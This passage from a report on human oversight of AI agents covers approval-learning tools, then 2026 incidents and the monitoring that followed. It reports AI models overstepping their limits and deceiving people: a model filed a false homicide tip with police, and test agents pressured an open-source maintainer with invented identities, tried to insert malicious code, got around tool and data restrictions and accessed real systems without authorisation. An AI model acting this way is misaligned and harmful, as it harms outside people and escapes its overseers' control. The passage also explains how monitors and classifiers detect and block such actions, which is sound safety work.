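- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead and Hedwig flags it for inspection after the run.
- Below 0.20, it waits for the developer.

The timing argument applies to the middle band, because a flag after the run is useful only if someone can undo the action. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig does not yet use reversibility as a sign of risk, so a developer who wanted to be sure about deletions would have to write a firm rule for them.

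Another weakness of learning from approvals is that developers may give them without reading the changes. Five approvals for one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file again, even if the developer read none of the changes, and the developer then has fewer chances to correct Hedwig. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which may limit the problem.

The researchers tested Hedwig with invented decision histories rather than real people. Two programming tasks involved 11 file changes. For a cautious developer, another model judged that four needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two more. Claude Code, given the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about two and missed two that the instructions explicitly covered. For a permissive developer, none of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig still asked four times, while Claude Code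 never asked.

This was a single run, and the researchers call it illustrative. They left out Claude Code's ordinary permission requests, so the comparison covers only whether the model itself chose to ask. It provides no evidence about supervising several agents, because Hedwig cannot yet delegate to sub-agents.

### A false police tip, found two months later

The following two incidents happened in July 2026 during tests of AI models, which one might expect to be supervised more closely than ordinary use.

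Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: running commands on an outside server that had a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and getting around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

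On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police web form while making up and performing example tasks for randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the perpetrator's description near the scene of an unsolved killing. The page contained no such description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but these instructions did not rule out sending forms.

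The test ran automatically, and no one was effectively on the loop. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police said the tip had been flagged as spam and never went to investigators, so their own screening seems to have limited the damage.

Because sending a form takes an instant, a person watching the screen would have had to understand the message while the model was still filling it in to stop it. A gate on form submissions would have held the message for as long as necessary. Quick detection after the form was sent could still have helped, because Anthropic could have asked the police to disregard the tip before anyone acted on it. After two months, it would probably have been too late if the tip had reached a detective.

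Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Three days of activity at the AI Security Institute

The tip was over in a moment, but a week later an episode at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, lasted long enough for someone to interrupt it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. As usual for such tests, it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

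In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test that affected or targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer.

This went on between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The time needed to stop the agents, s, was therefore short, and nearly all the delay came from n, the time needed to notice them. Live monitoring could not have recalled a message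 an agent had already sent to a stranger, but it could have prevented later ones.

The project's maintainer kept the malicious code out by refusing to approve it. For the project, that review was an approval gate with a human in the loop, and it worked even though the maintainer didn't know about the test. A maintainer reviewing a stranger's code has more reason to be suspicious than someone answering the fiftieth routine request from their own agent. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases.

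The runs were also less separate than they looked. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. A reviewer who reads each of these independent runs by itself may not see where an agent got its idea. Cursor's hook data created a similar problem for sub-agents, because it did not show which conversation had started them.

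AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and tighter network controls for these tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They will also check that tasks can be solved in the intended way, because some of the prompts had been wrong. AISI is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

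### Searching the logs, and blocking before the alert

An audit of old runs can take a long time to find problems, even when the logs are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in July and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering material for the evaluation group METR.

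Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so at this scale a model has to do the reading, and people see only what it reports.

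For future tests, Anthropic has also added a check that acts before harm occurs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. If it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and then alerts a person. As with the developer's relay on Reddit, the person's reaction time hardly matters, as long as the classifier recognises the danger. It would probably not have stopped the police tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to have internet access and filled in a form that anyone could use.
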